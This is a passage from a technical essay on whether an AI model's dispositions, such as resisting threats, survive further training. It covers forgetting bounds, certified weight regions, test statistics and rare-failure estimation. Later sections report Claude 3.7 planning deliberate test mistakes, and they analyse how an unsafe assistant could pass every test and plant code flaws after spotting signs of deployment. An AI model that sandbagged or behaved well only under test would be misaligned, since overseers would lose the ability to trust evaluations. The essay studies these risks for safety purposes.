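| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

All three solutions change the new-task output from 2 to 0, so with the same unit of noise each has a KL of 2²/2 = 2. Choosing the solution with the smallest KL on the new task therefore cannot separate them, even though they give three different responses to a threat.

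The example shows that zero loss on old data does not guarantee an unchanged disposition. It doesn't show how often dispositions change in large networks, or that they are more likely to reverse than to weaken slightly. A network with thousands of features per layer may handle code and threats in nearly separate directions, so that training on one barely affects the other. Its old data may also share so many features with threats that keeping its responses to that data steady also keeps its responses to threats steady. The toy model is close to the worst case, because the disposition shares a feature with the new task but none with the old data. Only experiments can show how close real models come to this case.

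The developer can fix the toy model by adding (0, 1), with target +1, to the replay data and giving the model more capacity. Two weights cannot fit all three targets, because fitting (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires both weights to be 1, which gives 2 at (1, 1) instead of 0. With equal emphasis on each target, training settles on weights of 1/3, and the developer can at least see the conflict in the remaining loss. Adding a third weight, on the product x₁x₂, resolves it. Weights of (1, 1, −2) give the required outputs of +1 at (1, 0), +1 at (0, 1) and 0 at (1, 1).

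Extra capacity alone would not have preserved the disposition, because no training example required the model to keep it. If the third weight starts at zero and the replay data still leaves out (0, 1), ordinary training ends at (1, 0, −1), and the response to a threat is 0.

Even the repaired model keeps only what the developer sampled. At (1, 2), which represents ordinary business with a stronger threat attached, the original model returned 3, but the repaired one returns 1 + 2 − 4 = −1. To catch that change, the developer would have to think of (1, 2) and put it in the replay data or the test set.

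## What do theorems that bound forgetting promise?

The techniques described so far protect behaviour on inputs that a developer has collected. A theorem might do better, because a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers have proved several upper bounds on forgetting, and some methods confine training to a region of weights in which a chosen property provably holds. These results help a developer keep a strategic disposition to an extent that depends on which inputs they cover and what assumptions they require about the rest.

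### A bound on forgetting, term by term

Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, prove a bound that applies to any model and any training algorithm. They use a framework called PAC-Bayes, in which training produces a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. For a neural network, we can picture a cloud of slightly different weights around the trained ones. Let Q_old be the cloud after the old task and Q_new the cloud after further training. Let D_old and D_new be the distributions that supply the two tasks' examples. Forgetting is then

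F = L(Q_new, D_old) − L(Q_old, D_old)

where L is the expected loss on fresh examples, so a model gains nothing by memorising its old training data. D_old appears in both terms, which means that forgetting has no value until somebody has named an old distribution.

The theorem puts a ceiling on the new model's loss on the old task. For any positive number λ fixed in advance (unrelated to the penalty strength in the earlier formulas),

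L(Q_new, D_old) ≤ L̂(Q_new, S_new) + (1/λ) · KL(Q_new ‖ Q_old) + (1/λ) · log E[exp(λ · (L(h, D_old) − L̂(h, S_new)))]

where E averages over models h drawn from Q_old. Subtracting the old model's loss from both sides gives a bound on forgetting. The right-hand side has three parts:

- The new-task loss, L̂(Q_new, S_new), is the retrained model's average loss on its sample of new data. A developer can read it off the training run.
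- The movement term, KL(Q_new ‖ Q_old)/λ, grows as training carries the cloud away from where it started. If both clouds are Gaussian with the same spread σ in every direction, the KL is the sum of the squared weight changes divided by 2σ², which makes this term a close relative of the weight penalties.
- The disagreement term compares each old model's loss on the old task with its loss on the new sample. It is what allows a loss measured on new data to say anything about old data.

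Friedman and Meir say that the disagreement between domains "can be hard to quantify in general". This is partly because the largest values dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose λ is 200 and 99% of the models in the old cloud do equally well on both tasks, while the other 1% have a loss 0.5 higher on the old task. The average difference is only 0.005, but the disagreement term is about 0.48.

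To apply the theorem to resistance to threats, a developer would have to take D_old to be a distribution of threat scenarios and estimate the old models' loss on it. The disagreement term does not involve the new model, so the developer could make this estimate before capability training begins. But the estimate would require a sample of threats, which the developer could use to test the new model directly. Friedman and Meir also needed old data in their experiments, where they used a test set from each old task to stand in for that task's distribution.

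On small problems the bound is fairly tight. In one experiment, a model learned 100 tasks in sequence, each of them to sort points by which side of a line they fell on. When all the lines lay within 10 degrees of a reference angle, the average loss over earlier tasks at the end of the sequence was 3.2%, against a bound of 5.3%. When the line turned by a right angle halfway through, the loss was 10.2% and the bound 12.0%. The bound on forgetting jumped at the turn because the old model was a poor starting point for the new tasks and had to change a lot.

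### What an average allows in a rare case

Suppose a theorem guarantees that capability training changes the probability of conceding by at most e on average over the tested distribution, counting every change as positive. Let p be the share of high-stakes situations in that distribution, and c the average change within them. They contribute p · c to the overall average, and the other situations cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore

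p · c ≤ e, so c ≤ e/p

If e is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the upper bound on c is 1,000. A probability can change by at most 1, so the guarantee does not constrain the change in the high-stakes situations.

| Share of high-stakes situations | Ceiling on their change if the average is 0.001 | Average needed to hold their change to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
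| 1 in 1,000 | 1 (no constraint) | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 (no constraint) | 0.0000001 |
| none | no ceiling | no average is small enough |

An average of one in ten million would be enough in the one-in-a-million case, but sampling error alone makes it very hard to prove. When Friedman and Meir state their bound in terms of the new task's true loss, they add a correction for having only m new-task examples. With losses between 0 and 1 and the best choice of λ, this correction is at least √(log(1/δ)/2m), where 1 − δ is the confidence level. Reducing it to one in ten million at 95% confidence would take about 150 trillion examples, even if the movement and disagreement terms were zero.

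Forgetting is the difference between two average losses, so improvements in some situations can cancel declines in others. This makes it a weaker quantity than the average change in this calculation. A model could go from always right to always wrong in the one-in-a-million situations, improve by one in a million everywhere else, and show practically no forgetting. Cancellation is a real possibility, since forgetting was negative by the end of all three line-sorting experiments in Friedman and Meir's main results, where the later tasks had improved features that the earlier ones shared.

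A developer can strengthen the guarantee for threats by making D_old a distribution of threat scenarios only. But an average change of 0.001 over those scenarios still allows a complete reversal on one in a thousand, and the bound doesn't limit changes on any kind of threat that D_old leaves out.

### Assumptions that would carry a guarantee further

Domain adaptation is the study of when a model trained on one distribution, the source, will work on another, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the standard bound for a model h that sorts inputs into two classes. Leaving out sampling error, it is

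error on target ≤ error on source + ½ · d + J

J is the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on the two domains. The divergence d runs from 0 to 2 and measures how well the class of models under study can distinguish the two domains. A developer can estimate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no mistakes.

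One step in the proof is more useful here than the final theorem, because it doesn't involve J or require knowing the correct response. For any two models in the class, their disagreement rates on the source and the target differ by at most ½ · d. A developer could apply this to the old and new checkpoints, scoring each response as conceding or refusing. The checkpoints' disagreement rate on threats is then at most their disagreement rate on tested inputs plus ½ · d.

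A classifier can tell extortion from a request for code almost every time, so ½ · d is close to 1, and the bound would hold even if nearly every response to threats had changed. If the tested inputs are threat scenarios that closely resemble the target ones, d may be small enough for the bound to be informative.

A developer can check this for two sets of scenarios that somebody has already written. The check needs no labels, but it needs samples from both domains, and nobody has a sample of the threats a future adversary will make. The sampling error is also large for flexible models because it grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways a class of models can sort inputs. For a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network, the formula in Ben-David and colleagues requires about 80 billion scenarios from each domain to bring the sampling error below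 0.1.

Some assumption about the two domains is unavoidable. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied learners that have labelled source data but only unlabelled target data. They considered three assumptions:

- Inputs from the two domains look alike.
- Some single classifier does well on both.
- Any given input has the same correct label in both, a condition known as covariate shift.

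They proved that if inputs from the two domains do not look alike, or if no classifier does well on both, the remaining assumptions cannot guarantee success for any algorithm. Covariate shift is the easiest of the three assumptions to grant for threats, since the right response to a particular threat should be the same in a test as in deployment, but it isn't enough. If the old checkpoint resists the threats in the test set and can already write passable code, that is some evidence that one classifier can do well on both domains. It is harder to show that the inputs look alike, because that again requires a sample of future threats.

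Giving more weight to the tested inputs that most resemble the target is not a reliable repair. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* describes pairs of tasks in which this reweighting helps a great deal on one and does serious damage on the other, and the learner cannot tell from its data which task it faces. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, so a large collection of realistic threats would be valuable even if nobody had decided the right response to each one.

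Overlap assumes that no situation is more than C times as likely among the high-stakes situations as it is in the tested distribution. The average change in the high-stakes situations is then at most C times the tested average, and the earlier ceiling of e/p is the case where C equals 1/p. Overlap is therefore useful only when C is small. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) derives a bound that measures how much overlap is missing and applies directly to a model's learned representations of its inputs. But two inputs can have similar representations because the model has discarded the detail that made one of them a threat, and the paper treats the error from such lost information as unobservable. Nobody can check overlap in the inputs for future threats either, because nobody knows how likely an adversary is to produce any particular message.

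A smoothness assumption would limit how much the change in the model's response can differ between nearby situations. If it differs by at most L per unit of distance, and the response to a tested scenario changed by 0.01, then the response to an untested scenario at distance r changed by at most 0.01 + L · r. This bound would cover situations of zero probability, which no average can do. It requires a measure of distance between scenarios and an upper bound on L, but comparing pairs of scenarios gives only a lower bound, however many pairs are compared. A good disposition may also require the response to change abruptly between similar scenarios. The descriptions of Schelling's homeowner who will call the police and the one who will blow up the house differ by a few words, and a well-trained model should respond to them very differently.

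A known relation between tasks can support stronger results. Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, assume that each later task's inputs are a transformation of earlier inputs, and that the same true function gives the correct output in every task. Rotated images of handwritten digits fit this description. They point out that earlier bounds, including Friedman and Meir's, grow with the distance between the two tasks' distributions. If the second task's inputs are the first task's multiplied by s, that distance grows in proportion to s² − 1, which is 99 when s is 10. Peng and colleagues' bounds depend only on the logarithm of s.

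A developer can make this assumption true for scenarios it generates, for example by adding a threat to routine price negotiations according to a fixed rule, but it cannot check that real extortionists follow that rule. Peng and colleagues also measure error as an average over tasks and inputs, which can stay low even when errors on rare cases are large.

Another of Friedman and Meir's results needs only a looser relation between tasks. It concerns an idealised learner that weights every candidate model by how well it fits the data. If candidates that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, the bound on that task's loss does not get worse however many tasks follow. But the basic version of the bound includes the average loss of candidates drawn before any training. For a choice between refusing and conceding, that loss could be 50%, the same as choosing at random. Checking whether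 the relation holds for threats would require scoring many candidates on a sample of threats.

The theorems in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* rely on the old and new behaviours being far apart. The paper models the outputs as two clusters, with a share α for the old behaviour and 1 − α for the new. Training on new data alone with forward KL drives the old cluster's share to zero, even when the model already represents both clusters perfectly. Reverse KL, measured against a target that still includes the old behaviour, is lowest when the old cluster has the correct share α. It disturbs the old cluster only to the extent that the clusters overlap, and for Gaussian clusters this disturbance shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between them.

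For this to work, someone has to put the old behaviour into the target. Each cluster also has its own parameters, unlike the shared weight in the earlier two-weight example. Even then, rarity weakens the protection. When the clusters do not overlap, a model that drops the old behaviour entirely but is otherwise correct has a reverse KL of log[1/(1 − α)], where α is the old behaviour's share of the target. That is about 0.69 when the share is one half and about 0.000001 when it is one in a million. The best solution still keeps the old behaviour, but its loss is then barely lower than that of a model that drops it. A developer can estimate the separation between clusters for scenarios it has written, but not for threats it has not thought of.

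### Certified regions of weights

A different kind of guarantee comes from limiting how much the weights can change. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) presents InterContiNet, which gives every weight an interval instead of a single value and keeps the weight inside it during later training. Interval arithmetic then gives a range for each of the network's outputs. According to the paper, this method cannot give reliable guarantees for layers that depend on statistics of the data, because nobody can foresee how those statistics will change.

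In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest region of weight settings in which they can certify that every setting keeps the model's average score on the old task within a stated limit. A region containing only the current weights would qualify but would allow no learning, so the method gives each weight an interval and widens the intervals for as long as the worst case stays within the limit. During later training, the developer moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge. The guarantee holds for any new data, even data chosen by an adversary. A penalty on moving the weights gives no such guarantee, because a strong enough reward for the new task can outweigh it.

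In the two-weight example, such a certificate can be correct even though the model has lost the disposition. Suppose the developer requires an output of at least 0.5 on the one old input, (1, 0). The interval for w₁ can then run from 0.5 to 1.5, and w₂ has no effect on the output for this input, so it can take any value. The certified region therefore includes the weights (1, −1), with which the model gives way to threats.

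If the developer also requires an output of at least 0.5 on the pure threat (0, 1), w₂ must be at least 0.5. This prevents the reversal, but it also makes the new task's target impossible to reach. The same conflict arose when the developer replayed the threat.

Searching for the largest region can make the gap worse. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their search tended to widen the intervals of weights that contributed little to the model's output and to leave the decisive weights almost fixed. As with the Fisher values, the weights that contribute little include those that matter only under threat, unless the old data contain threats.

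The certificate also concerns an average over the old task's distribution. The developer estimates this average from held-out examples and corrects for sampling error. Those examples must be independent draws from the distribution, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that this rules out choosing them by a heuristic. A test writer who composes threat scenarios is choosing examples by a heuristic.

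In their language experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified macro-accuracy, which gives each class equal weight however rare it is. This deals with the problem of averages for any rare class the developer has labelled in advance. They took text representations from five existing models, trained a single linear layer on top to detect hate speech, and certified a region for that layer before updating it on other datasets. The guaranteed accuracy was high enough to be useful, but the underlying models stayed frozen. Interval bounds get looser as a network gets deeper and wider, and in a deep network the early layers may be left almost unable to change. Capability training normally changes the whole model, so these experiments fall far short of certifying it.

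*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) bounds the worst case instead of an average. It uses small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. A rule labels every unsafe move in every square, and the method certifies a region of weights in which the agent's most probable move is safe in every square that has an unsafe one. Suppose a square has three safe moves and one unsafe move. If the safe moves together have a probability above 3/4, the unsafe one has less than 1/4 and at least one safe move has more, so the most probable move is safe. The certificate requires a margin of this kind in the worst square, regardless of how often the agent visits it, for every setting of weights in the region.

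They then trained agents on a new layout and tested them again on the old one:

| Training method | Frozen lake: dangerous squares handled safely | Frozen lake: safe episodes | Poisoned apples: dangerous states handled safely | Poisoned apples: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

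On the frozen lake, forgetting a few squares ruined many episodes because those squares lay on the agent's path. In the second world, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, the two uncertified methods also made the agent unsafe in some states. But it never acted unsafely along the paths it took, so a developer who looked only at episodes would have concluded that nothing had changed. All three methods learned the new frozen-lake layout perfectly, so the guarantee did not hinder learning in this small case.

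Anisimov and colleagues can cover every situation because they can list them all and a simple rule identifies the unsafe moves. They also assume that the agent always takes its most probable action, whereas developers usually have language models choose among likely responses at random. A similar certificate might be possible for an agent that negotiates through a short fixed menu of offers and replies, but it is infeasible for free text. A 100-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms, and nobody has a rule that picks out the threats among them or labels the unsafe replies.

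## What does a clean set of test results show?

Nobody can yet certify a whole language model's free-text output, so developers test the model instead. They run hundreds or thousands of probes on the new checkpoint and count the failures, such as the times it gives in to a threat it should resist. A count of zero is evidence that the model kept the disposition, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of probes, how they relate to one another and where they came from.

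### The rule of three

Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of the tested distribution, and the developer draws n probes from that distribution independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

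| Independent probes, none failed | Highest failure rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

(For ten probes the table gives the exact figure, because 3/n is a poor approximation when n is that small.)

Some useful claims need very few probes. In the earlier deterrence example, threats became profitable once the target conceded more than 23% of the time, and twelve clean probes are enough to put the average concession rate below that. But a threatener looks for the wording that works best instead of choosing a message at random, and an average over the probes puts no useful limit on how the model responds to that message.

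The rule also applies to changes between checkpoints, which a certificate has to address. The developer gives the old and new checkpoints the same n probes and counts how often their most probable answers differ. If they never differ in 3,000 probes, the two checkpoints disagree on less than about 0.1% of the tested distribution.

Related probes provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a developer writes 100 threat scenarios and words each one 30 ways, which gives 3,000 probes. If a model that gives way in one wording of a scenario does so in all 30, the extra wordings add no information, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate is below 3%. If the model instead gives way in half the wordings of each bad scenario and never in the other scenarios, 30 wordings will almost certainly expose any bad scenario tested. A clean result then shows that fewer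 than 3% of scenarios are bad, so the overall failure rate is below 1.5%. That is still fifteen times the 0.1% limit that 3,000 independent probes would have supported.

Scoring errors weaken the result too. A grader can mistake a concession for a sensible compromise, and if it misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Selecting among checkpoints weakens it more. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on fresh probes, and each has a true failure rate of exactly 3/n. Each then has a 5% chance of a clean result, but the chance that at least one comes out clean is 64%. A developer who releases that one and quotes the rule of three overstates the evidence.

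### A benchmark for decision theory

In 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced a set of test questions on Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. In Newcomb-like problems, an agent's choice carries information about what similar agents, such as its copies, will do. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 are capability questions of the kind described earlier, and a second expert checked their answers. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions.

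The other 130 are attitude questions. One asks whether the model recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where a yes counts as agreeing with EDT and a no as agreeing with CDT. This question can't separate EDT from FDT. On some other questions an answer can agree with both EDT and CDT, or with neither.

Epoch AI's chart shows only accuracy on the capability questions. A developer checking for a lost disposition needs the model's answer to each attitude question, because the share of answers that agree with EDT could stay at 60% while ten answers switch from EDT to CDT and ten others switch from CDT to EDT.

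Some change in a model's attitudes would not be surprising. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cites Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability correlated with attitudes more favourable to EDT. This doesn't establish that making a given model more capable will change its attitudes. Further training can also push the other way. It moved Kimi K2.6's answers towards CDT, and how far they moved depended on the question's wording.

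If all 130 attitude answers survived capability training unchanged, the rule of three would put the rate of change below 2.3%. Even that bound is optimistic, because Oesterheld wrote most of the questions himself rather than drawing them at random from a larger population. At best, it applies to other questions he might have written in the same style.

### Stated attitudes and actual choices

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, which is closer to action than answering a quiz. Some prompts told the model how similar its opponent was to it, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

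As the stated similarity rose, six of the nine models went from always defecting to always cooperating, with the switch complete between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, then fell back to 0% as the similarity rose further. A developer who tested Claude Haiku 4.5 only at the two ends of the scale would have seen it defect both times and missed the cooperation in between.

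Small changes in presentation also mattered. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same score as a measure of difference. Three models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Each rate comes from ten samples, so a recorded 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

These games were still hypothetical, with nothing at stake outside the conversation, and they told the model that the other player was a copy of it. A purchasing agent haggling with a supplier's agent may not be told that both run on the same checkpoint, and would have to work that out in the middle of a long task while following its user's instructions. A quiz question about copies can show what the model recommends once someone has described the situation correctly. It doesn't show whether the model would recognise the situation itself, or act on its own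 recommendation when doing so costs its user money.

### Estimating failure rates too small to sample

Running more probes stops helping long before failure rates become negligible. If the true rate is one in a million, 10,000 probes will find no failures 99% of the time, and that clean result would look the same if the rate were one in a trillion. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines whether other methods could tell these cases apart.

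They used small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a particular token being the model's most probable next token. They specified eight input distributions exactly and ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each to find the true rates. They then tested how well methods that use less computation could estimate those rates.

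Importance sampling methods search for inputs that trigger the event, then correct the estimate for having searched. Suppose the event has a probability of one in a million, and the search produces triggering inputs 10,000 times as often as the original distribution does. About 100 of 10,000 draws will then trigger the event. Each counts for 1/10,000, so the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million. The correction requires the exact probability of each input under the original distribution. If the search finds no triggering input, the estimate is zero.

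The other family of methods uses activations, the internal numbers a model computes on the way to an output. These methods fit a distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs and calculate how much of it would produce the rare token. One version splits each activation into two parts and recombines the parts across activations, so a thousand activations yield a million combinations. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than these methods, and that both did better than plain sampling.

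Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated rates from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion on the same benchmark. Their method reaches a very rare event through a series of less rare ones, since one in a billion is nine successive steps of one in ten. It starts with a population of activations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It discards those that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and shifts the copies randomly while keeping them above the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each round.

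The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu penalised errors. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous failure has good reason to prefer overestimates, although a tendency to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound. The search-based methods often returned zero for the rarest events, which is the worst possible error for this purpose.

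The true rates are uncertain too. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, so the reference figure has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu also acknowledge that some activations their method finds may not correspond to any text a person could type. And producing one token in a four-layer model is very different from making a concession over several turns of negotiation.

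### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used full-sized models from Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from the fact that a model that refuses a request in every test may still have a small probability of complying. They call this probability the request's elicitation probability. Developers can measure it by sampling many answers to the same request or by reading the model's output probabilities directly.

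The largest elicitation probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. In an invented example, the most dangerous request in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a concession, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so a tenfold increase in requests has multiplied it by 2/3. The method assumes that this continues:

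| Number of requests | Exponent (base 10) | Highest chance of a concession |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

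They also tested something closer to a strategic disposition. They generated 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that give a model a role such as sales assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. But when no prompt in the test set had pushed that probability above one half, the average error was 0.14. So the forecasts were less accurate when the tests had found nothing, which is when a developer most needs them.

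Even so, a developer can already use the basic idea. Suppose capability training raises a model's chance of conceding to a scripted threat from one in a million to one in a thousand. A hundred sampled answers would probably all be refusals before and after training, but measuring the probabilities would reveal the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, presents a way to make such measurements for a given request with less computation. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method steers the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then uses importance sampling to correct for the steering.

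### Rare within a distribution, or outside it

All of these methods require someone to supply a distribution of inputs or a list of requests. Wu and Hilton need the distribution in exact mathematical form. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source, and note that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Parulekar and Liu write that their estimates are "not certified bounds on harmful behavior under arbitrary deployment prompts".

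Better estimators would not remove this limit. If two checkpoints behave differently only under a kind of threat that the tested distribution leaves out, even a perfect estimator would give the same failure rate for both.

Lowering the failure rate on the test distribution still helps with mild shifts. By the overlap argument from the previous section, if no input becomes more than C times as likely in deployment as it was in testing, the failure rate grows by at most a factor of C. A rate of one in a billion would be at most one in a thousand after a millionfold shift. The 0.1% bound that 3,000 clean probes support would guarantee nothing after a shift of that size. But an adversary who chooses one message and sends it every time can make C enormous.

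Wu and Hilton reply that one can choose a distribution wide enough to cover anything the model could meet in deployment. No input is then strictly outside it, but the probabilities can become extremely small. If the distribution covers all 100-token messages evenly, each one has a probability of about 10^−470. Even if 10^300 different messages would make the model concede, their combined probability would be about 10^−170, and the methods tested so far reach only about 10^−9.

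A narrower, more practical choice is to instruct a language model to write threats and use its output as the distribution. The model assigns a computable probability to every message, which importance sampling requires, and most of its messages would be relevant. The resulting estimate would improve on a few thousand handwritten probes. However, it would weight each threat by how likely the threat-writing model is to produce it, which differs from how likely an opponent is to send it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A threat-writing model trained today would be unlikely to include that detail.

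### When the model can recognise a test

So far the model's response to a message has depended only on the message. The developer also learns less from a test if the model can detect signs that it is a test and respond differently. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this using the example of a coding assistant that goes through 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, does 10,000 real jobs. Before the tests, the developer thinks the assistant is equally likely to be safe or to want to plant security flaws.

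If an unsafe assistant planted flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, it would almost never pass the tests, so a clean result would cut the odds that the tested assistant is unsafe from 50:50 to less than 1 in 20,000. If an unsafe assistant could always recognise a test, it would behave well until it was deployed, and the odds would stay at 50:50 however many tests the developer ran.

If the assistant can't tell tests from real jobs at all, it has to plant flaws at the same rate in both. Assuming it gains nothing from honest work, its best choice is to plant a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in the 10,000 jobs. Testing therefore catches many unsafe assistants and limits how many flaws the others plant.

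The intermediate case is the most relevant to high-stakes situations. Suppose real jobs sometimes contain a sign that could never appear in a test. When such signs are common enough, an unsafe assistant does best by behaving well until it sees one, so it passes every test, however many there are. A serious extortion attempt might well contain such signs, for example a large payment that has visibly gone through or proof that the attacker holds the model's weights, both of which test writers would find hard to fake.

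A model can behave differently on tests than it does elsewhere without having a hidden plan. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to stop digital organisms from replicating fast by checking their replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. A developer who keeps choosing checkpoints by their results on one familiar set of probes could be applying a similar pressure.

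Language models were already recognising some tests in 2025. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 was given a biology test and documents saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to make some deliberate mistakes, then concluded that the situation looked like a test of ethics, and it submitted correct answers. The researchers expected such awareness to improve steadily as models became more capable.

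An agent's decision theory can also affect whether it acts the same way in a test as in deployment. Suppose one instance of an agent takes a test and, if it complies, the developer deploys a second instance in an identical situation. Neither instance can tell whether it is being tested or deployed. The agent's payoff is 3 if the deployed instance defects, 1 if the deployed instance complies, and 0 if there is no deployment.

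An EDT agent treats its own choice as strong evidence of what the other instance does. If it defects, the test instance has probably defected too, so it expects about 0. It expects 1 from complying, so it complies. A CDT agent holds the other instance's choice fixed. If it expects that instance to comply, it has an even chance of being the deployed one, so defecting is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5. Complying is worth only 1, so it defects. The two theories can also agree. An agent that can randomise may settle on defecting a quarter of the time under either theory, and if the agent knows that it has already passed and is now deployed, defecting is worth more under both.

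Kovařík and colleagues mention choosing an AI's decision theory as one possible way to make the AI easier to evaluate. That could work for a model that has just been trained to use the chosen theory. After capability training, a developer could rely on this method only if the model still used that theory, which is part of what the tests were meant to check.

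## Do dispositions that were not tested change when a model is trained further?

Training can change a model's views on decision theory even when the subject never appears in the training data. The most direct demonstration is an August 2026 experiment on Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6, described in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*. The researchers rewarded the model for its choices in short games, then asked it abstract questions that were not part of the training.

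### Twin prisoner's dilemmas

Each game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. The other player was another instance of Kimi with the same weights and the same prompt. One instance's payoffs were:

| | Other instance cooperates | Other instance defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | +1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | +2 | 0 |

The researchers used 32 prompts that presented this choice in different settings. In one prompt, two market stall owners each decide whether to hold their price or cut it. None contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory". Some raised the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 2 points to 10. Kimi answered each prompt 16 times at every training step. The training ran for 70 steps, for a total of 35,840 answers, and changed only a low-rank adapter of rank 32.

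An answer's grade was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15 answers to the same prompt. Training made an answer more likely if its grade was above the group's average and less likely if it was below. With *k* cooperators in a group of 16, a defector's grade is 2*k*/15 and a cooperator's is (2*k* − 17)/15. The defector is ahead by 17/15, or about 1.13 points, whatever *k* is:

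| Cooperators among the 16 answers | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The group average is the share of answers that cooperate, so a model that always cooperates earns 1 point per game and one that always defects earns nothing. Training still moves towards defection, because it compares answers within a group and never compares a cooperative group with a defecting one. The comparison holds the other 15 answers fixed, as a CDT agent holds its copy's choice fixed.

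One reader objected that a training method must be broken if it lowers the average reward. The researchers replied that standard reinforcement learning generally does this when copies of a model play each other, and cited theoretical work by Bell and colleagues (2021). Developers could instead give each instance the pair's total reward. With the payoffs in the first table, cooperating adds one point to that total whatever the other instance does, so training would favour cooperation. The researchers think AI companies probably do something like this when they train agents to work in teams. If so, production training might push a model away from CDT.

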